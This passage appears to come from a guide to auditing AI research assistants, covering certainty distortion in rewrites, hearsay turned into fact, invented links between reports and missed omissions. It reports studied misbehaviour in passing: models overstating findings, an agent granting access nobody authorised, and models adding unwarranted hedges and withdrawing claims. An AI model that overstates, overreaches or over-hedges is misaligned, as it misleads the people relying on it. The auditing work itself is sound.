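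Repeated rewriting can make overstatement worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of radiology sentences in 20% of cases after one paraphrase, and in 40% after paraphrasing its own output five times. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite. A research assistant also rewrites its material several times, from passage to note to finished text, though how distortion builds up between its agents is part of tracing errors.

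Larger models were not consistently better, and they didn't all err in the same direction. These results are for newspaper rewriting:

| Model | Raised certainty | Lowered certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% |

GPT-5.4 made scientific findings sound less certain twice as often as it made them sound more certain, although it mostly raised certainty in radiology reports. An auditor who looks only for overstatement would miss most of its changes to the scientific findings.

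Belem and colleagues also tested whole abstracts, which is closer to what a research assistant does. Certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the claims they could match, and rose 3 to 11 times as often as it fell. They haven't validated this version of the measure against human judgments to the same standard, so they call the result initial evidence.

### What to do when people disagree about certainty

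To test the model judge, 129 people compared 240 of the sentence pairs. Their agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25). Alpha has the same end points as Cohen's kappa, but also works for more than two people and for ordered scales. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings correlated more strongly with the average human rating than a typical participant's did (0.47 against 0.34). The model is therefore a reasonable substitute for one participant, though one participant's rating is not very reliable on this task.

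Averaging helps only slowly. If alpha is roughly the reliability of one person's rating, a standard formula (Spearman-Brown) gives the reliability of the average of $k$ people's ratings:

$$\frac{0.25k}{1 + 0.25(k - 1)}$$

Five raters would reach about 0.63, and reaching 0.8 would take twelve. Twelve is too many for any audit of a valve answer, so an auditor shouldn't use one person's ratings to report that the answer scores 4 out of 5 for certainty, or that 30% of its claims are overconfident.

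Causal wording is also hard to rate consistently. In *Causal language and strength of inference in academic and media articles*, pairs of reviewers rated the strength of causal language in academic studies on three levels and agreed only 47% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed evenly among the levels. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* uses a seven-level scale but cites evidence that readers don't consistently distinguish several of the middle levels.

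Copying the exact words into the sheet, as the valve example does, is more reliable. Two engineers who disagree about how certain "may have contributed" sounds can still agree that the phrase is missing from the claim. They can then ask whether the managers would decide differently after reading the investigator's wording. That is still a judgment, but it is the one the protocol requires, and the named third person can settle any disagreement.

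### Hearsay that turns into fact

A rewrite can also drop the person who made the claim. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that receives the message "someone said Alice was promoted this morning". Its memory system stores that Alice became an administrator on August 3, 2026. A later step reads this and gives Alice access that nobody authorised. In the valve archive, a maintenance note might record that a fitter had heard the seals at one station were faulty, and the assistant might write only "faulty seals".

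A model judge often fails to catch misleading notes. Kwon tested two models on 44 notes written by a memory system, 20 of which a person had marked as likely to mislead a later reader. Given the same question as the person, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 6 of the 20 and Claude Sonnet 5 caught 10. Their explanations for passing the others included that the note "accurately captures the core fact". They had checked whether the note kept the claim, but not whether it kept the claim's source and the doubts about it.

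Kwon's own program, which mostly compares lists of words for hedging, attribution and negation, caught 19 of the 20. But about one in four of its flags was a false alarm, and it did worse on 46 invented cases with deliberately unusual phrasing, where it caught 58% of the misleading notes and Haiku caught 92%. Word lists work well for negation because English has few ways to say "not", but they work less well for attribution, which can be phrased in many more ways.

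Models find more when they are asked narrower questions. Kwon also gave Haiku single sentences and asked whether each one hedged or attributed its claim, and in which words. Haiku found 79% of the hedged sentences and 60% of the attributed ones, while the word lists found 62% and 45%. Precision was similar. A model judge that fills in the comparison sheet should likewise answer one row at a time and quote both texts.

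These tests were small and had one labeller, whose second pass over 40 notes agreed only moderately with the first (kappa 0.47). How often qualifications are lost also depends heavily on the documents. Among bad notes from conversations that Kwon had written to contain hearsay, 11 of 20 had lost a hedge, a source or a similar qualification. Among bad notes from business email, only 2 of 29 had, and the rest contained false or unsupported claims. It therefore makes sense to check attribution most carefully in handover notes and interview records, and less carefully in laboratory tests.

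### What a request for caution repairs, and what it costs

Telling an assistant to be careful can make it overstate findings more often, depending on the wording. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a generalized conclusion nearly doubled. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, as its generalized summaries fell from 31 to 24.

Instructions that name the problem work better. When Isch and colleagues asked models for caution, unhedged causal claims fell to an average of 5% across the five models, though the request didn't help GPT-4.1. Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported, and keep the original certainty. Distortion fell from 64.3% to 41.9% in newspaper rewriting and from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrasing. With the instruction about certainty, rewrites raised certainty about as often as they lowered it, but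 about 40% of them still changed it.

Changing the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its wording, is not a dependable fix. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend the lowest setting because it produced fewer generalized conclusions, but Belem and colleagues found more certainty distortion at that setting.

Models can also be too cautious. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6-astra added the most qualifications that had no basis in the paragraph, and it explicitly withdrew 7.9% of the original claims. Asking for scientific accuracy had much the same effect, but asking the models to polish the text did not.

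Much of this caution was justified. Two PhD students compared a sample of GPT-6-astra's changes with the full papers, and both considered 28 changes to claims warranted and 10 unnecessary. The added qualifications were less useful. Of 60 from three models, both students called 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. Four human readers found GPT-6-astra's cautious versions harder to read, while AI reviewers gave cautious versions higher scores. A company that uses a model judge to choose its assistant could therefore choose one that hedges too much. These models were revising arguments rather than summarising sources, so the rates may not apply to research assistants. The sheet should still record lost certainty as well as added certainty.

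Telling models to distrust all stored notes is even worse. In Kwon (2026), *Manufactured Confidence*, this instruction made all five models refer every decision to a person, even when the notes were correct. When Kwon gave three of the models a reliable directory to check the notes against, they made the right decisions again.

Stricter checking has a similar drawback, as it can flag sound summaries as faulty. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) describes a judge's checklist for summaries of conversations. A revision added checks, including ones for opinions stated as fact and reported speech treated as real events. The share of sound summaries that passed then fell from 78.4% to 54.9%.

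A company that can change how its assistant takes notes could also have it record each claim's source and certainty in labelled fields. For the valve, the note would have a field for the cause ("seal hardening"), one for certainty ("may have contributed") and one for the source ("investigator's opinion"). Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, had models compress the same claims with the source and certainty either in labelled fields or in a bracketed remark. Under tight word limits, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the qualification in 30% of cases with fields and 14% with brackets, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it in 56% and 41%. Even with fields, Haiku lost the qualification, or the whole claim, about 70% of the time at those limits.

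## Checking conclusions that combine several passages

Suppose the assistant corrects its wording at the engineer's request and now reports everything in Report 1182 faithfully, including the investigator's doubt. The last sentence of its answer is still wrong: "The seal hardened early because the supplier cured batch 7 at too low a temperature (Reports 1182 and 3067)." An auditor who compares this sentence with one report at a time may miss the error, because it is in the step from the two reports to the conclusion.

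Checking reports one at a time can also lead a checker to reject a sound combined claim, since no single passage is enough to support it. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge each document before answering. They included the label "partially supports" because, they explain, models limited to "useful" and "useless" refuse to answer whenever no single document settles the question.

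### Five steps for a combined claim

1. Write down every premise the conclusion needs, each with its passage. Include the premises that the assistant left unstated.
2. Check each premise against its passage, like any other claim.
3. Check that names, terms, dates and conditions refer to the same thing in every premise.
4. Assume that all the premises are true, and ask whether the conclusion follows.
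5. Find out whether a source drew the link or the assistant did.

The first step takes the most care, because the false premise is often one that the assistant never wrote. It helps to write the argument for someone who knows nothing about valves and will accept only what is on the page. For the curing claim, this gives five premises:

| Premise | Passage | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| The leaking valve came from batch 7 | Report 1182 | Supported |
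| Its seal hardened early | Report 1182 | Supported |
| The supplier cured batch 7 at too low a temperature | Report 3067 | Supported |
| The valve's seal came from the batch in Report 3067 | Report 3067 sends those rings to another type of valve | Contradicted |
| A low curing temperature makes these seals harden early | None | No support |

The first three premises, the only ones visible in the answer, all pass. The fourth fails at the third step of the procedure, where the auditor should note what each name that occurs in more than one premise refers to and who assigned it. Here the same number refers to a production run in Report 1182, where the valve maker assigned it, and to a delivery in Report 3067, where the seal supplier assigned it. Such coincidences are common. If the maker has numbered its valve batches from 1 to 40 and the supplier its deliveries from 1 to 60, every valve batch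 shares its number with a delivery.

An engineer might supply the fifth premise from a textbook, but the conclusion still wouldn't hold, because the leaking valve never contained one of those seals.

Technical terms can mislead in the same way. Al Kalbani and colleagues asked three tools to record what each of 102 articles meant by "Spanish plume". Some articles use the term for a stream of dry air and others for the wider weather pattern around it. For each of the two meanings, the tools agreed with the human classification in 64% to 75% of articles. A tool that confuses the two meanings could combine a temperature measured in the airstream with a claim about the whole weather pattern. Even "31 bar" may need checking, because it could mean absolute pressure or pressure above atmospheric, which differ by about 1 bar.

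### A link that holds

Suppose Report 2315 describes a V-type valve that leaked on 12 April 2016, when gauge PG-14 read 38 bar. Report 2290 states that the gauge read 4 bar too low from March to May 2016. The assistant combines the two reports and soundly concludes that the valve leaked at about 42 bar, above its rating of 40 bar.

Both reports give the same gauge number, and the leak falls within the period of the fault. The auditor should also check whether the gauge was 4 bar out at high pressure or only at the low pressure where a technician happened to test it. This check is easy to miss. If Report 2290 records the same error at 20, 30 and 40 bar, the conclusion follows by addition, and the pressure at the leak would be below the rating only if the correction were wrong by more than 2 bar.

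The claim that the valve leaked above its rating appears in neither report, so the assistant inferred it. This is acceptable, but the assistant should label the conclusion as an inference and cite both reports. If an investigator had made the inference, the assistant would need to attribute it to them, and the auditor would still have to check it, because an investigator can also confuse batches.

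Labels that mark statements as inferences need a definition. Al Kalbani and colleagues told their tools to label each statement as a direct finding, an author's interpretation or an inference across articles. The prompt didn't define "inference across articles", and both expert reviewers found the labels unclear. A workable rule is to label a statement as the assistant's inference if no single passage would persuade a careful reader of it.

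### Removing a passage and changing an identifier

The five steps test whether the conclusion is sound. An auditor can also test how the assistant reached it by altering a copy of the archive and asking the question again. As with tests of single citations, this takes several runs on each version of the archive.

In a *removal test*, the auditor deletes one passage that the conclusion needs. Without Report 2290, the assistant should say that the April leak happened at 38 bar. Without Report 3067, it should make no claim about curing. In an *identifier test*, the auditor changes a name or number so that the passages no longer refer to the same thing. If the auditor changes the gauge's identifier from PG-14 to PG-41 throughout Report 2290, the assistant should no longer correct the pressure.

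The link in the curing claim is already false, so there the identifier test serves to find out what misled the assistant. The auditor can rename the seal delivery from "batch 7" to "batch 52". These are the possible results for the curing claim:

| Change | Curing claim | Likely explanation | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete Report 3067 | Disappears | The assistant was using the report | Whether the link is sound |
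| Delete Report 3067 | Remains | It has the claim from another report or from training | Which of the two |
| Rename the delivery | Disappears | The shared label joined the reports | Whether the search simply stopped finding Report 3067 |
| Rename the delivery | Remains | The assistant joined the reports by topic, or from general knowledge | Whether another report still uses the old label |

The removal test shows which passages the assistant relied on, but not whether the link it drew between them is sound, because the assistant may need both passages even to invent a link. The identifier test gives better evidence of soundness. If the assistant ignores a changed gauge number, it probably never checked that the gauges were the same, and its original answer about the April leak was right partly by luck. Changing the number could also affect which reports the search finds. To rule that out,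 the auditor can give the altered reports directly to the model.

If a model reaches the same conclusion after a passage is removed, the result is hard to interpret because the model can also draw on its training. Its training data may have said that badly cured rubber ages faster, so it could offer that explanation without any report. *AuthTrace* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 2,099 questions about the works of five Chinese writers without giving it any documents. The model scored 6.5 out of 100 on questions that need one document, but 19.0 on those that need three or more. Broad questions may be easier to answer partly from memory or by a plausible guess.

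Benchmark makers also use removal tests. *XL-DocBench* (2026), a set of questions about very long professional documents, kept a candidate question only if a model judge found that removing any one of the selected sections made it unanswerable. Human experts later marked the pages that each answer needed, and 27% of the 1,519 final questions needed only one page. This may be partly because the researchers rewrote questions after the removal test, and they acknowledge that the test doesn't prove every section necessary. They also rejected questions that a model could answer without any document, which was the most common reason for automatic rejection.

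The published experiment closest to an identifier test changes a fact instead of a name. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, hid sentences in book text of up to a million characters. One sentence might say that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is who can't eat Brandade, a dish that contains fish. Two versions of the test added a second sentence with a linking fact. This fact agreed with common knowledge in one version and contradicted it in the other, where the model had to follow the text anyway.

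The open model GLM-5.2 gave the expected answer in 79% of cases when the linking fact was true and 72% when it was false, while GPT-OSS-120B dropped from 28% to 8%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash still got most answers right but cited the evidence for them less often. Even when the linking fact was true, some models seldom cited it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the main sentence 65% of the time and the linking one 21%, perhaps because it had already learned the linking fact in training. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model cited every premise it used.

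### Swanson's method: a link as a hypothesis

Don Swanson's work on fish oil is the classic case of a legitimate link that no source had made. According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, Swanson noticed that patients with Raynaud's syndrome tend to have thick blood and platelets that clump together easily. Other papers reported that an ingredient of fish oil reduces both. Swanson (1987) used 25 articles on fish oil's effects on blood and 34 on how similar changes might help Raynaud's patients, and no citations connected the two groups.

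In the general pattern, one set of papers connects A with B, another connects B with C, and nobody has connected A with C. Swanson concluded only that fish oil *might* help, which left the question open for a trial. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes one with 32 patients, who took either fish oil or olive oil without knowing which. Swanson quoted the researchers' conclusion that fish oil "may improve tolerance to cold exposure". But the hypothesis was too broad. PeaceHealth's *Raynaud's Disease (Holistic)*, a consumer health page, reports that the oil helped people with the primary form of the disease but not those whose symptoms came from another disorder.

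Shared terms alone are weak evidence that two topics are linked, and they are not enough to justify a trial. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked possible partners for Raynaud's by the number of related terms they shared with it, and fish oil came 1,025th. Swanson's case also depended on the direction of the effects, because an oil that thickened the blood would have had just as much in common with the disease.

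For the valve, an assistant could use the same pattern to suggest a better explanation than curing. According to Report 1182, the valve was on a hot-water line. Suppose a laboratory report shows that the same seal material hardens within a year at that temperature. "Heat may have hardened the seal" is then a reasonable hypothesis, and the engineer can test it by comparing seals of the same age from hot and cold lines. If the assistant writes "Heat hardened the seal", the auditor should fail the claim, even though both premises are true.

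### Indirect comparison: a link with a margin of error

Meta-analysis, which combines the numerical results of several studies, has a stricter method called *indirect comparison*. If one study compares A with B and another compares B with C, this method estimates the difference between A and C.

Suppose one laboratory trial finds that seal A leaks 2.0 litres an hour less than seal B, with a standard error of 0.6. Another finds that seal B leaks 1.0 litre an hour less than seal C, with a standard error of 0.8. No trial has compared A with C. The estimated difference is the sum of the two effects:

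$$d_{AC} = d_{AB} + d_{BC} = -2.0 + (-1.0) = -3.0$$

Errors in independent trials can partly cancel out, so the standard errors don't simply add. Their squares do:

$$SE_{AC} = \sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.8^2} = 1.0$$

Seal A therefore leaks an estimated 3.0 litres an hour less than seal C, with a 95% interval from about 1.0 to 5.0. This estimate is less precise than the one from either trial. An assistant that reports "3 litres an hour less" without the interval leaves out a main result of the calculation.

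The formula also doesn't test whether the trials are comparable. Seal B must be the same product in both, and conditions that change the size of the effects, such as temperature or pressure, should be similar. This requirement, which meta-analysts call *transitivity*, is a numerical version of the third step, and "batch 7" would fail it. If the first trial used water at 90 °C and the second at 15 °C, the formula would still give −3.0, but that figure may be wrong for both temperatures.

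### Does it matter how far apart the passages are?

It seems natural that models would make more mistakes when the evidence is scattered. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, tested this in October 2026 with a benchmark called LURCH. It measures three properties of a question, apart from the length of the text. *Evidence scope* is the share of the text that is evidence. *Evidence dispersion* is the share of all the other text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. If the text has $L$ tokens, $S$ of them are evidence, and the stretch from the first evidence token to the last is $H$ tokens long, then

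$$\text{scope} = \frac{S}{L} \qquad\qquad \text{dispersion} = \frac{H - S}{L - S}$$

Suppose a model receives 10,000 tokens of reports about the April leak. The passage with the gauge reading occupies tokens 2,000 to 2,059, and the passage about the faulty gauge occupies tokens 7,960 to 7,999. Together they contain 100 tokens of evidence, so scope is 1%. Of the other 9,900 tokens, 5,900 lie between the two passages, so dispersion is 5,900/9,900, or about 0.60. If only 99 tokens lay between them, dispersion would be 0.01.

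*Reasoning depth* is the number of steps in the longest chain from the evidence to the answer, where each step depends on the one before. Looking up the reading and the gauge error are both at depth 1, because neither depends on the other. Adding them is the second step and comparing the sum with 40 bar is the third, so the depth is 3. It would be 4 if matching the gauge numbers counted as a separate step. The two models that drew the chains for LURCH gave the same depth for only 66% of questions, so depth is a fairly rough measure.

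LURCH has 6,550 questions from 17 existing sources, with texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. The researchers removed questions that a model had answered correctly without the text. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, then answered each question three times. The table gives the estimated change in score when one property rises from the 25th to the 75th percentile of its task and the others stay the same:

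| Property | Change in score (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence scope | −2.14 | −3.07 to −1.20 |
| Context length | −1.66 | −2.49 to −0.83 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.60 | −2.35 to −0.85 |
| Evidence dispersion | −1.10 | −1.84 to −0.36 |

The same increase in text length lowered scores by 2.0 points when the evidence was widely dispersed and by 1.1 points when dispersion was low. The paper's abstract states that performance "degrades sharply" with length when evidence is dispersed, which is strong wording for a 2.0-point drop.

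Scores were even lower on questions that combined these properties. On the 164 questions above their task's median on all three properties, but not extreme on any, scores were 5.4 points below average. On questions high in both dispersion and depth, they were 8.0 points below average, but 62% of those questions came from a single source, which asks for counts and comparisons across scientific articles. These are also only associations, since the researchers didn't move the evidence around within a text.

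For an auditor, the effects of distance are too small to justify skipping a combined claim because its passages are close together. The number of documents involved may be a better guide. In *AuthTrace*, a model that received exactly the right evidence scored 81.6 out of 100 when it came from one document, 71.1 when it came from two and 69.8 when it came from three or more. Most of the drop came with the second document. The questions in the three groups differ in other ways too, so some of the drop may have another cause. (Mistakes in the steps where an assistant merges documents are part of tracing errors.)

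In both of these tests the model had all the evidence, while a research assistant has to find it first. Banerjee and colleagues tested a search over news articles with questions that need two to four facts each. The top ten results contained at least one of the facts for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%. An assistant that finds only some of the facts might invent a plausible link to fill the gap, although the study counted only missing facts, not invented links.

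### Getting the assistant to list its premises

An assistant that wrote out its premises would save the auditor much of the first step. In *FindLink*, Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to do this for research on digestive cancers. For each premise, the model records the statement, the statement's origin, the source passage, how well the passage supports the statement, the study's conditions, and whether the finding is positive or negative. The origin field separates what a study observed from what its authors proposed, so that a proposed mechanism isn't mistaken for an established one.

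The model then writes a *support plan*, which connects the premises and lists the unresolved conditions. An ordinary program checks that the plan has the right form and that every source reference leads to a real passage. The model writes its answer only after this check, and may report the individual findings while describing the connection between them as unproven.

On 1,545 test questions, FindLink scored 87 out of 100, compared with 68 for the same model trained only to give answers. The gain was largest on questions about possible connections between findings, where the score rose from 61 to 88. A version without the support plan scored 79 on those questions, even though it identified the relevant premises slightly better than the full system. Finding the right premises and judging what they establish together therefore seem to be partly separate skills. The full system was weakest at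 judging whether there was enough evidence.

Commercial models scored below 30 on the same scale, but this is weak evidence about their reasoning. The scale rewards answers that match the benchmark's own records, and nobody had trained these models to produce such answers. A model judge's overall ratings were much closer, at 4.3 out of 5 for FindLink and 3.6 for GPT-5.4-mini. The test also covers only one field of medicine and supplies the evidence in advance.

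Wei and colleagues make clear that FindLink's program doesn't check whether the conclusion follows from the premises. It would pass the curing claim because Reports 1182 and 3067 both exist and contain the cited passages. The records would help only if the model noted that one "batch 7" is valves and the other is seal rings, and then compared the two entries.

*ScholarStack* (2026), a system that stores research findings for reuse, also rejects a synthesis if its citations don't lead to stored facts. It marks every cited item as supporting, opposing or limiting the conclusion. A "limiting" column would be useful on the valve sheet too, for facts like the hot-water line that restrict where a claim applies without contradicting it.

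An auditor who asks an ordinary assistant for its premises shouldn't expect a complete list. In *DocScope*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models to give the pages, the exact regions on each page and the facts behind their answers to questions about long documents. Even the best model on this measure gave a complete chain of evidence for only 29% of its correct answers. The other 71% didn't necessarily rest on bad reasoning, because the standard was strict and models did worst at marking the regions. But the auditor will usually have to fill in part of the chain.

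### How often do assistants invent links?

There seems to be no good estimate of how often research assistants invent links between passages when they answer from a large collection. Most studies measure whether the final answer is right or whether single citations hold up, and an invented link can pass a check of single citations. The list of error types by Yu and colleagues has no category for invented links. The closest is "synthesis hallucination", which covers any claim in a report that the retrieved evidence doesn't support.

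The most direct test is still that of Lee and colleagues (2024), who used Wikipedia pages about different people or things that share a name. A model gave a "merged answer" if it listed several answers without saying which person or thing each belonged to. This is close to the confusion over "batch 7", but a merged answer doesn't necessarily include a false causal claim.

Al Kalbani and colleagues had experts read whole syntheses, which is probably the best way to find invented links, but they didn't count those links separately. The experts did find related mistakes. One tool abbreviated "capping inversion" as CIN, which stands for "convective inhibition", a different concept. The experts also noticed that all three tools had missed a sound link: Spain lies on the path of air arriving from Africa, which is central to the debate about where the plume comes from.

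A company that wants an error rate for its own assistant will have to check a sample of the assistant's combined claims. For each claim, the auditor can record which of the five steps it failed, if any. The sample needs to be fairly large to be reassuring. If an auditor checks 20 randomly chosen combined claims and finds no invented links, the true rate of invented links could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

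## Finding what the answer left out

The checks on citations, wording and combined claims all start from a sentence in the answer, but an omission leaves no sentence to check. An auditor could approve every word of the valve answer without learning that valves with hardened seals held in the laboratory trial in Report 4410.

Every answer also has to leave things out. The assistant read 24 relevant reports and cited two, and an answer that repeated all 24 would be no use to the engineer. Counting what is missing therefore says little, and someone has to decide which of the missing facts the reader needed. (Reports that the search never found call for the elusion test instead.)

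Omissions may well be more common than unsupported statements. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written summaries of patient charts, in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 statements that the chart didn't support.

### When a missing fact misleads

News researchers have also had to separate harmless omissions from misleading ones. *RCMN* (2026) defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants, whether or not the message's statements are true. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) gives the example of an article that reports a drug worked in a clinical trial but omits that the trial had 30 participants, lasted two weeks and was paid for by the manufacturer.

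For an audit, an omission misleads if the missing fact would change the conclusion, its certainty, or what the reader does next:

| Missing from the answer | What it would change | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Report 1190 also records the leak at 31 bar | Nothing that matters. It confirms a pressure the answer already gives | Harmless |
| The leaking valve was on a hot-water line | The action. The engineer might replace seals on hot lines only | Misleading |
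| Twelve valves with hardened seals held 40 bar (Report 4410) | The certainty of the cause, and probably the order for new seals | Misleading |
| The gauge read 4 bar too low in April 2016 (Report 2290) | The conclusion about that month's leak, if the answer counts it as a failure at 38 bar | Misleading |

The last row shows that the ruling depends on both the answer and the omitted fact. If the answer never mentions the April leak, the engineer doesn't need to know about the gauge.

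Many misleading omissions are easy to repair. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) found that misleading news previews usually kept the topic of the full story but changed its implication. Adding the missing background or condition often corrected them, though previews that misled about causes or scale tended to need more rewriting. In the valve answer, adding "on a hot-water line" repairs one omission. Adding Report 4410 is harder because the sentence about the cause must also change.

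People and models need a written rule to judge importance consistently. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied AI scribes, programs that draft a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation. Two models that graded the importance of the same details without a rubric barely agreed (kappa 0.18). With a written rubric, two models reached 0.66. The second test used a different pair of models and different details, so the rubric may not explain the whole difference, but the difference is large. The valve protocol's definitions of major and moderate errors serve the same purpose as the rubric.

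### Listing the key facts

To find omissions, assessors in retrieval research list the facts that a complete answer should contain, mark the *vital* ones, and then look for each fact in the answer. *NuggetIndex* (2026) traces this method to the question-answering tasks at NIST's Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where researchers call these facts nuggets.

Suppose the engineer asks the assistant for a two-page report on V-type failures. A colleague who hasn't seen it lists 20 key facts from the relevant reports and marks 8 as vital. The assistant's report contains 11 of the 20, including 6 of the 8 vital ones. The citation for one of those 6 points to a maintenance note that doesn't mention the fact.

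| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of all key facts | 11/20 | 55% |
| Vital coverage | 6/8 | 75% |
| Vital coverage, counting only facts with a supporting citation | 5/8 | 62.5% |

Which figure to use depends on the purpose. The report gives the engineer deciding about seals 6 of the 8 vital facts, but the engineer can confirm only 5 by following the citations. Neither percentage is enough to determine whether the report passes. If one of the two missing facts is the laboratory trial, the report fails under the valve protocol, because omitting evidence that could change the decision about parts is a major error. The auditor should therefore name the missing vital facts next to the percentage.

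The colleague should take the key facts from the original reports rather than from an older human-written review, because such reviews have gaps too. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the same consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

### How two TREC tracks scored coverage in 2025

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a track, one of TREC's shared tests, in which systems answered long, many-sided questions in up to 400 words. Several language models extracted key facts from the relevant documents and sorted them into "vital" and "okay". NIST's assessors then edited the lists for 22 of the 105 questions, rewording some facts and splitting others. The main score was the share of vital facts that the answer fully expressed. The track checked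 citations separately.

The organisers scored the answers with different mixes of human and automatic work. These are the results for the two systems that did best by hand:

| Key facts | Matching to the answer | LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | Kun-Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models wrote them, assessors edited them | Assessors | 37% | 39% |
| The same edited facts | GPT-4.1 | 50% | 48% |
| Models only | GPT-4.1 | 53% | 49% |
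| Models only, from documents that models also selected | GPT-4.1 | 41% | 43% |

The first two rows use the same facts and the same answers, so the 13-point rise for the first system comes entirely from GPT-4.1 accepting matches that the assessors rejected. Automatic matching raised the scores of all 20 systems that had human scores, by about 9 points on average. The last row is lower again, probably because a different set of documents yields different facts, some of them harder to cover.

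Automatic scores still ranked the systems in much the same order as human scores, especially when people had edited the facts. Automatic matching can therefore help a company choose between two assistants, but a model's count isn't enough to establish that an answer contains half of the vital facts.

The second track, RAGTIME, had stricter rules. Systems wrote short reports from about four million news stories in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*). Assessors wrote the key facts as questions with answers, about 16 per report. A fact counted only if the sentence that expressed it had supporting citations. The best systems covered only about 23% of the key facts by this standard.

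That figure is low partly because of the rules. Reports were limited to 2,000 characters, roughly a page, so they had to leave out some facts. When one system was allowed 10,000 characters, its automatic score rose from 48% to 64%. The rules also required every document cited in a sentence to support the whole sentence by itself. The sound conclusion that a valve leaked at 42 bar would have earned no credit, because it needs one report for the gauge reading and another for the gauge error.

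Human and automatic scores differed even more than in the RAG track. The program Auto-ARGUE, running on Llama 3 70B, gave one system a coverage of 50%, while the mostly human assessment gave it 23%. The two methods' rankings by coverage had a Kendall correlation of 0.55, which means they ordered more than a fifth of all pairs of systems differently. Auto-ARGUE had also been given the human-written key facts. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) points out that Auto-ARGUE's good results in an earlier test depended on such facts too, so the program is only partly automatic.

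Because of an error in assigning the work, assessors judged only 17,071 of the 25,032 pairs of sentences and citations behind the human scores, and GPT-5 Mini judged the rest. It was so strict that the coverage scores ranked systems almost exactly as if it had rejected every citation, so the true coverage could be somewhat higher than 23%.

The length of the list also affects the coverage score. In a trial run, models wrote the key facts from passages that assessors had highlighted, and produced 146 per report instead of 16. An answer that covers 12 facts would score 75% against a list of 16 but 8% against a list of 146, so coverage scores are comparable only if they come from the same list. Model-written lists also make the score easier to game because, as *Insider Knowledge* (2026) notes, a competent system can reproduce or approximate them.

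### Why model judges miss omissions

Skipping the list and asking a model judge whether anything important is missing works badly, though it would take much less effort. One reason may be how language models process text.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The best models scored about 70% on F1, which combines precision and recall. When the task was to find added lines instead, the three models tested scored over 99% on poems and at least 86% on changes to computer code. Models did much better at finding missing lines when a marker showed where each one had been. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model's attention mechanism, which links each word to other words in the text, has nothing to link to at a gap.

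Those models are from early 2025, and an auditor's task is different because nobody has a complete version of the valve answer to compare with the assistant's. Fox and colleagues tested something closer to that task in August 2026.

They made 500 pairs of clinical notes. One note in each pair was complete, as measured against a list of facts from the consultation's transcript, and the other was the same note with one error. In 293 of the 495 pairs they used for the main results, the error was an omission. In the other 202 it was an added or altered statement. A model judge read the transcript and one note at a time. The researchers then measured how often it gave the flawed note a lower score than its complete twin, counting ties as half:

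$$\text{paired discrimination} = P(\text{flawed note scores lower}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{tie})$$

Fox and colleagues tested eight designs for a judge, which differed in whether the judge checked only accuracy or also completeness, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score, and whether they asked it once or eight times. Paired discrimination, which is 0.5 for a judge that guesses, was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Even the best design scored the note with the omission lower in 43% of pairs and tied in 41%.

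Those figures overstate how well the judges would do in practice, where there is no complete version of the note to compare against. On single notes, the design with the highest catch rate flagged 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones. Telling a yes-or-no judge to check completeness made it flag more notes of both kinds. An automatic search for better prompts gave no improvement that held up on new notes.

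More reasoning raised one judge's paired discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, but the judge also improved on added and altered content, so the gap between omissions and these other errors remained. A Gemini model showed the same gap in two of the designs, although in one of them it detected some omissions in single notes.

People may not have this particular weakness. In an earlier experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether omissions or false statements. The doctors still did poorly, missing about two thirds of the omissions, and the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

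### Listing facts first and checking each one

Fox and colleagues found two methods that worked better. Both replace the open question "is anything missing?" with many closed ones, such as "does the note record the penicillin allergy?"

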